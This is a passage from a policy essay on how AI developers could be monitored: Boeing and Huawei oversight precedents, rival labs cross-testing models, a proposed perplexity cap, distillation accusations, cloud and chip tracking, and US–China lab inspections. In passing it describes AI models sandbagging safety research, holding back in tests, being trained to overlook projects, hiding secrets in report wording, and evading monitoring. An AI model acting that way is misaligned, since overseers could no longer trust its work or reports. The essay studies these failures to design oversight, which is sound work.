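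The annual reports stopped appearing after 2021, although Huawei equipment was still in use. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributes the decision to stop publishing them to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government has since ended the board's work and says that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it.

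### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. It used to appoint these employees individually. Under a newer system, which covered Boeing from 2009, the FAA authorises the company, which runs a unit of employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed the members of its unit, who numbered about 1,500. The FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

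Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know this.

A committee of the House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Regulators' guidance assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result but did not report it to the agency. The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded reported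 undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The respondents may not have been typical, but Boeing had little reason to exaggerate the problem in its own survey.

In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Better protection for the certification unit would not have stopped them, because they dealt with the FAA separately. The House committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so the agency might not have acted on a concern even if one had reached it.

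Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve new members of a manufacturer's unit and to assign its own safety advisers to them. It also penalises companies that interfere with the members' work and requires manufacturers to disclose information about critical systems. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still do so through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

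The pressure continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. Earlier that year the FAA had renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. In late September 2025 it also let Boeing resume issuing the final certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA. The FAA had withdrawn that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

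### Getting findings out of the company

Both groups of inspectors were experts with access that an outsider would struggle to match. At Banbury, an agency with reasons to distrust Huawei vetted the staff, took the lead in choosing their managers and received their findings at the same time as the company. At Boeing, an engineer with a concern usually had to raise it through managers who were also responsible for delivering the aircraft. The contrast fits Tirole's model, in which a company finds it harder to suppress evidence when several parties hold it. But the contrast could have another cause, because Britain was checking a foreign supplier and the FAA a national champion, and a government may look harder at a company it distrusts.

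AI developers' internal safety teams are closer to Boeing's position. Under the White House accord, each company's own staff check that its monitoring works, while the company sets their pay and wants to release its models on time. A developer could copy the Banbury rule by having these staff send serious findings to an outside body and to management at once. Developers with embedded evaluators would still need this rule, since employees may know about problems that nobody shows the evaluators.

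AI training differs from these cases in three ways. The FAA can withdraw the power it has delegated and ground an aircraft, while the laws in California, New York and the European Union do not require anyone's approval to start a training run. Huawei accepted unusually intrusive inspection because it wanted British customers and hoped to reassure other governments, and an American laboratory selling at home has less need to do so. The inspectors at both companies examined products their employers intended to sell, but a developer that hid a training run would not assign its safety team to check it, so the team would have to hear about it from colleagues.

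## Competing labs, chip makers and cloud companies as monitors

A developer's safety team might miss a hidden training run, but some outsiders could notice it through their normal work. Cloud companies rent out the chips, chip makers know how many they have sold, and rival labs study each new model closely. All of them earn money from the developer or compete with it, and a few do both.

### Labs that test each other's models

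In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each used the other's API, the paid interface that any programmer can use to send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the tests could run. Anthropic's team could not see the private reasoning that OpenAI's models write before answering. The companies exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings before publishing them on 27 August.

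In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on Claude played users and employers in more than a thousand long, invented conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the replies, almost always blind to which model had written them. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best public models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with drugs, spyware or attacks on sporting events, often after a simple direct request.

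OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time on questions designed to make models invent facts.

Calvert's argument implies that Anthropic's praise for o3 is the most informative part of the exercise, since a rival has little reason to offer it. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o needs more checking, but the model was on sale, so an outsider could repeat much of the testing. Neither company saw the other's checkpoints, logs or unreleased models, so the exercise could not have shown whether a training run had broken a rule. OpenAI could also answer criticism of its older models by pointing to GPT-5,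 which it released after the tests.

On 1 August, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code to test GPT-5, which Anthropic said broke its terms of service. OpenAI called its use standard benchmarking and safety work. According to TechBriefly, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cut-off had nothing to do with the joint exercise. Even so, the same queries can serve a safety test or an effort to beat competitors, and the host decides which purpose to assume.

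OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a firmer, legally binding deal to test each other's models, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed in September 2026. The deal would have included API access to commercial models and a promise not to keep the data, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Rai describes the talks as ongoing, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites reporting that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Still, an OpenAI executive said that month that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

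### A limit measured by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that labs could use to limit one another. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(1/N)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

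A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. With natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further leaps at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to commit to a common limit that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

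Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and say these limits could change as safeguards improve. They complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a cost, without being able to tell what its rivals were doing.

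Perplexity has one clear advantage over counting operations, which can miss strong models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because better methods have reduced the computing a strong model needs. Even a monitor who counted Anthropic's operations perfectly could have found most of those models below California's threshold.

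Outsiders cannot check the perplexity figures because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Reuters noted that the proposal did not specify who would verify the safety milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Labs also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so a loss of 0.8 at one lab is not the same as 0.8 at another.

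Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it describes the model after pre-training and so misses what reinforcement learning adds. His evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

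| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warns that a cap would push labs towards smaller pre-trained models with more reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks can teach a model to raise its score by improper means. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models misbehaved less than its smaller ones, though the larger ones may also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

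The measure is also easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the argument that a lab could adjust its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Labs have always competed to lower the loss, but a cap would give them a reason to raise it. In Sanchirico's model, evidence deters cheating when it costs a cheat more to produce than an honest party, but a lab that gamed the loss this way would bear almost no cost.

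Anthropic is a competitor with its own views on what to limit, but OpenAI's Pachocki had already conceded the main point in his essay, which acknowledges that reasoning methods greatly increase a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Anthropic's Kaplan would add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with embedded auditors checking the numbers. A rival lab can make some of these measurements, but only after a model is public.

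### What a rival gains by accusing or excusing

A lab that exposes a competitor's breach may delay the competitor's next model and win some of its customers. But it also gives the competitor a reason to expose its own breaches, and it may lead to rules that bind both labs. If two labs test each other every year, each can stay quiet as long as the other does, without a payment or a written deal. This is Tirole's collusion problem with two supervisors, each holding evidence about the other.

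Companies' lawyers have reasons to avoid such evidence. Ehsan reports that Musk said a lab would face "enormous" liability if it released a model despite a rival's warning. That liability could deter a reckless release, but a lab can avoid the risk by never letting the rival inspect its models. Ehsan adds that two dominant labs certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer.

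Rivals sometimes report one another when the reward is large enough. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for colluding with Daimler over five years to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler received immunity for revealing the cartel, avoiding a fine of about €727 million. Competition authorities offer this immunity to give each cartel member a reason to inform on the others. No AI law offers a lab anything similar for reporting a joint breach.

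The case also shows why labs cannot simply agree on limits among themselves. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the Justice Department used it against American car makers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

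Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research and technical standards against the harm to competition, so two labs could probably test each other's models if they exchanged no information about prices, release dates or product plans. A promise not to build models more capable than an agreed limit is riskier because it restricts the product itself. Critics have already described the labs' informal slowdown agreement as a cartel, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The White House accord would be a weak defence because informal encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. A lab faces much less antitrust risk if it adopts a limit on its own or obeys one that Congress has enacted.

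American law, by contrast, largely protects asking the government to act against a competitor. This makes it legally easier for labs to accuse each other than to cooperate, and labs have made such accusations. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that labs that keep their weights private benefit from closer scrutiny of labs that publish theirs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who see a risk of regulatory capture, in which big companies shape safety rules to keep out competitors.

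### The distillation accusations

The best-known accusations concern distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that September, in material published with its paper in *Nature*, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

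In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account records and tips from partners, and that some of the records matched particular employees.

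In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing products.

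Anthropic's account is specific enough to be plausible, but only Anthropic holds the full logs, and outsiders cannot check how it matched accounts to companies. The logs record what the accounts asked Claude, but proving that the companies trained on the answers would require examining the training data. An accuser who wants to convince sceptics could let a neutral expert inspect the logs, as Milgrom and Roberts's argument about checkable evidence suggests.

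The accusers also benefit from the accusation. American officials and labs favour measures against distillation partly because such measures would keep China further behind. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington said a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

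ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports the second view. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation explains only part of that difference. Copying proven methods, buying similar training tasks and reading American researchers' blog posts also contribute.

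### Cloud companies

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, a techtrenches.dev blogger asked in *Same Song, New Ticker* how anyone outside the company would know. Only Anthropic knew the original date and would know the new one. The objection is fair, except that the company hosting the run could see thousands of chips start exchanging data at once. But Anthropic uses several suppliers, so none of them could be sure that the run had not begun somewhere else.

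Cloud companies measure what they sell, so they usually know how many chips a customer used, for how long and in which building. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that this makes cloud companies well placed to keep records for AI rules. They could identify customers, count chip-hours and often distinguish training a model from using it to answer users, all without reading the customer's data. A customer could still evade this monitoring by dividing work among providers.

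A cloud company can miss evidence in its own records until outsiders tell it what to look for. In 2025 Microsoft investigated its work for the Israeli military and found no breach of its terms. That August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft then investigated again, without opening the customer's files, and found that its own business records supported parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. In September it disabled some of the services.

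Suppliers also have large stakes in the developers they would monitor. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, worth some $135 billion, and booked a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in a single quarter, according to Ehsan. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Google does both and also sells a rival model, Gemini. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer and competition regulator, reported that such partnerships can give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers. Cloud companies would therefore be well-informed monitors, but they would have reasons to protect a good customer or to use what they learn against it.

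Musk's companies show how quickly these ties change. Fortune reported in May 2026 that Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, was taking $4 billion to become its "data landlord". The unsigned blog post *the anthropic trajectory* (2026) puts the number of chips at the data center above 222,000. If each were as fast as an H100, then at the 16-bit precision common in training they could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a little over five days, or in perhaps two weeks at realistic speeds. SpaceX, which signed the White House accord and develops its own Grok models, could therefore watch a rival's run of that size from start to finish, but it would also lose income if that rival went out of business.

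American law does not yet make good use of what these companies can see. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. That September it proposed quarterly reports from companies planning runs above 10^26 operations or owning very large computing clusters. Both proposals drew on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, before either had taken effect. An older order on identifying foreign cloud customers survived, but it does not cover training runs.

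The state laws impose duties on developers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power for a very large training run, and SB 53 left that duty out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control the renting of restricted chips as it controls their export. The act would give cloud companies a stronger reason to know their customers but would not require them to count the computing operations their customers run.

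### Chip makers and location checks

A chip maker loses track of most chips once it has sold them. One way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server to send it a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The real distance is probably under 1,000 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so a chip in Shanghai cannot pass as one in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometres away, unless someone has extracted its key.

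These checks would help a monitor count the chips in a country and notice when some disappear. They would not show what a chip is computing or who is renting it, so a Chinese company could still train a model on properly located chips in Malaysia. To find that out, a monitor would need the cloud company's records or chips designed so that both sides can check them.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a House version. As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad, and obliged exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected in a blog post that August that built-in back doors and kill switches would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. That is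 a serious concern about kill switches, but the bill required only location checks, reporting and a study of further security features.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose location checks. China had brought in about $17 billion of its revenue in the previous financial year, and a chip that reports its position to Washington is harder to sell there. Nvidia also invests in the labs that buy its chips, and agreed in November 2025 to put up to $10 billion into Anthropic. But it did not reject location checks entirely. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from reply times. Installation was optional, so a smuggler would not install it.

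Chinese officials treated the American proposals as a threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smuggling. The devices were in the packaging or the servers rather than the chips, but the report probably did not reassure Chinese officials.

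The suspicion has a strong precedent. The Washington Post's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020) describes how, from 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and rigged the machines to read customers' messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company's ties to the West. China's leading labs could likewise move to Huawei's processors to avoid American location checks, and American monitors would then lose track of the training runs they most wanted to see.

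## American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's labs

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that the United States and China each let the other's inspectors into its leading AI companies, which it calls whole-lab inspection. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, suggested the idea. Inspectors based in a lab could see what it was training whether it used Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. The proposal is a reply to sceptics who think a slowdown must wait years for monitoring technology that a hostile state cannot defeat and that gives away no secrets. Human inspectors could start much sooner if the two governments let them in.

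### What the inspectors would see

The inspectors would work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and computing records, which is about what its head of security can see. No embedded evaluator is known to have that much access. Anthropic, for example, withholds the design of its models from METR, but the inspectors could read the design in the code.

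AI Frontiers argues that inspectors with this access could enforce much finer limits than a cap on operations. Some of these limits apply to post-training, all the training a model gets after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose estimates Qian cites, projected that post-training would use 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. The table lists each limit with a likely way around it.

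| Limit | What inspectors would check | A likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems may not carry out AI research on their own | What the largest computing jobs are for, how long agents work unattended, how many chips run models for internal use | Many small experiments, none big enough to attract an audit |
| AI systems may not start training runs or approve releases | Who gave each approval | A manager who approves whatever an agent proposes |
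| Post-training may not add much general ability | Test results before and after, and the subjects the training data cover | A model that holds back in the second test |
| Some data centres may only run finished models | The equipment on site | Reinforcement learning, much of which consists of running a model |

AI Frontiers gives the most weight to the limit on automated research, because AI systems that design their own successors might improve faster than people could oversee them. Compliance with this limit is also the hardest to judge. An experiment that makes a model cheaper to run both serves customers and speeds up work on the next model. An American and a Chinese inspector could read the same log and disagree in good faith about the experiment's purpose, and repeating a measurement would not settle the disagreement.

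### Company records as evidence

AI Frontiers predicts that searching for forbidden runs will be mostly trivial, because AI companies already save logs of their experiments and computing jobs, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. This is plausible for a lab's ordinary work, since thousands of people cannot build a model together without leaving a trail of messages and job requests, and a false trail would take a lot of work to invent.

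However, companies designed these records for their own use. Once a foreign government can read them, staff have reason to discuss delicate matters in person, and managers have reason to log less. Records can be incomplete even when the host is fairly cooperative. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood its fuller set of transcripts only after the two groups noticed gaps, and Huawei for years sent the inspectors at Banbury only part of its code. A government could also order a company to move a project to separate, classified systems that the inspectors never hear about.

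Compute accounting could catch some omissions and false labels, which would help enforce a limit on the size of a run. But no meter shows whether a person or an AI agent thought of an experiment, so enforcing the limit on automated research would depend almost entirely on the company's own records.

### AI agents as the inspectors' readers

Complete records would instead be hard to review because they would contain so much text. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees who each write 100 messages a day. Reading one day's messages at ten seconds each would take almost 1,400 hours, or a day's work for about 170 people. AI agents working at the laboratory would add much more text.

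AI Frontiers therefore suggests that inspectors direct the company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trust, to pick out documents for people to examine. The choice of model matters as much as who employs the inspector, because a developer could train its own model to overlook certain projects. METR and Redwood faced a milder version of this problem when they investigated OpenAI's agents with help from a model in the same family.

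A model might also do a poor job of searching a laboratory's files for forbidden research without anyone at the company intending it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Searching the files is similar enough to safety research that a model might do the same there. The inspectors would then see a short list of suspicious documents, as they would at an honest laboratory.

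The inspecting state could bring its own model instead. Either the model would have to run on machines inside the laboratory, where the host might copy it, or the records would have to leave the building. The host would also worry that the model could hide stolen secrets in the wording of its reports. A model with published weights would be a compromise, since both sides could examine and test it beforehand, but researchers cannot yet reliably tell from weights alone whether a model has been trained to behave differently when it encounters a particular cue.

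Inspectors can at least test a model that reads the files by planting false evidence of breaches in them, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat checked auditors by repeating some of their readings. If the model finds all of 30 planted breaches, the inspectors can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten breaches of that kind. This assumes that the model cannot tell a planted breach from a real one.

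Two models, one chosen by each side, would be safer than one. Suppose the first finds 80 per cent of planted breaches, the second finds 60 per cent, and their misses are unrelated. If a document goes to a human inspector whenever either model flags it, the two together find 92 per cent. Treating a flag from either model as an accusation would produce too many false accusations, but here a false alarm only takes up some of an inspector's time.

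### Counting chips to rule out hidden projects

Inspectors inside declared laboratories would learn little about an undeclared one. AI Frontiers proposes looking for undeclared laboratories by requiring the main chip producers to hand over production and sales records, then comparing the totals with the computing power at declared sites. It would also check satellite images and electricity use as a precaution. Few companies can make advanced chips, and their factories are hard to hide.

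The chip count would have to be very accurate. On Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock, a 1 per cent error would leave the equivalent of 200,000 H100s unaccounted for, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in perhaps two weeks. A hidden project as large as a leading laboratory would probably stand out, but a hidden run at California's legal threshold of 10^26 operations would not. Instead of training from scratch, a cheat could also copy a checkpoint from a declared laboratory and continue with reinforcement learning elsewhere.

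Sales records show who first bought a chip, but the chip may since have gone elsewhere. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after confirming a relationship with a chip executive whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese agent. The government is investigating the chip executive for possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China calls the spying allegation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets had leaked. Whether or not the allegations are true, the affair is awkward for a plan that would use Nvidia's records as a main source of evidence.

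Counting chips inside China would also miss the ones Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department restricted such rentals on 16 November. China is building its own chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. As their share grows, the count will depend more on factory records that only Chinese companies and officials hold.

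### What the inspectors would take home

AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn a lot about their rivals' methods but expects this to change little, because so much leaks already. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and describe breakthroughs to colleagues on company-wide channels. A determined state can bribe or coerce insiders, hack the networking software or tamper with hardware before it arrives.

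ChinaTalk's estimate implies that Chinese laboratories already halve their lag by following American work closely. A lag of six or seven months remains. Scarce chips explain some of it, but some presumably comes from methods that have not leaked. American companies certainly act as if they still have secrets. Anthropic does not share its architecture with METR, so it would hardly share it with a Chinese official.

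The proposal's fallback makes this worse. According to AI Frontiers, if either country refused or expelled inspectors, the other could slow its rival's AI development by force, for instance by poisoning training data or attacking chips as Stuxnet attacked Iran's centrifuges. An inspector who had walked through the data centres and read the code would know where such an attack would do the most damage. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that a state will refuse inspection for this reason.

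A stolen method would be worth less while both sides kept to the limits, because the thief could not openly use it in a forbidden run. But it would regain its value when the agreement ended, so the side that had learned more would have a reason to withdraw.

Daley's article in War on the Rocks calls for "filterability", which is nearly the opposite of open files. The inspected party should be able to confirm what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, and it should be possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. Daley regards it as conjecture whether anyone can do this for AI computing against a determined state.

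### Whether each government wants the other restrained

AI Frontiers expects political will to come from shared danger, since mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or an AI system out of control would hurt both countries whichever one caused it. Many people in the industry share this fear. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan, had signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI responded that the world might one day need to pace AI development, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

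The shared danger may matter less to whichever country is ahead. Daley notes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead has no incentive to accept monitoring, while the country behind may welcome it. Amodei's September essay argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer, and existing policy implied that larger was always better. Qian attributes this to a general anxiety about China, including its electricity, data and engineers as well as its models. If that is right, inspectors' reports on Chinese training runs would not calm the anxiety, because the runs are only part of what people fear.

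President Trump made the leading country's argument in September, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, putting the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The summit produced a channel through which the two governments can tell each other about AI incidents. The White House, which prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel relies on each government to report its own side's accidents, so it is the weakest form of participant-run monitoring. The two sides had already held a first AI dialogue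 in the month of the summit as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help each side run its own tests but would not let either check the other's. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump returned home and announced "joint guardrails" on AI, which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes as a new move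 for him, but he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would begin.

Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider could check such a promise only by reading a military command's records, which neither country is likely to allow. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Neither government has publicised a separate session of the dialogue. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

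Even talks without inspectors have some value as monitoring. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Chinese officials as good a reason to say little as it gives American officials to attend.

### Agreements limited to warning

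Daley's declaration-only agreement is designed for two governments that will not accept limits. Each would announce in advance any training run above a set number of operations, then carry it out under monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for controlled access to a site if something looked wrong.

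Each side could go on developing AI, but with more warning of what the other was doing, it would be less likely to start an emergency programme because of a rumour. Governments have accepted narrow agreements before when they could not agree on inspection. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

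A leader who expects a lasting advantage would refuse even this. The agreement would also miss capable models that take few operations to train, which Faisal says include most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A developer could evade it by dividing a run among several companies or countries. Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host the chips.

### Inspecting chips instead of laboratories

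The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that would ban large-scale AI training. *Article VII* would create an international agency to monitor the clusters of AI chips that countries declare, with a permanent presence at each one. The agency could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and it could rerun declared work at its own facility. It would check what the chips do, so it would not need to read a company's messages, and the draft aims to keep it from seeing secret or personal data on the chips.

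The agency could also restrict how the chips work, for instance by slowing the connections between them so that they could run models for users but not train a large one. This should be better at preventing pre-training than reinforcement learning.

Where the agency cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. An owner therefore gains nothing by withholding evidence, as Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical observer would want. But an innocent owner whose chips are hard to check would also lose the use of them. The institute believes that the alternative is probably human extinction, so it accepts more false alarms than a government whose hospitals and banks run on the same chips would.

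### A purpose-built inspectorate

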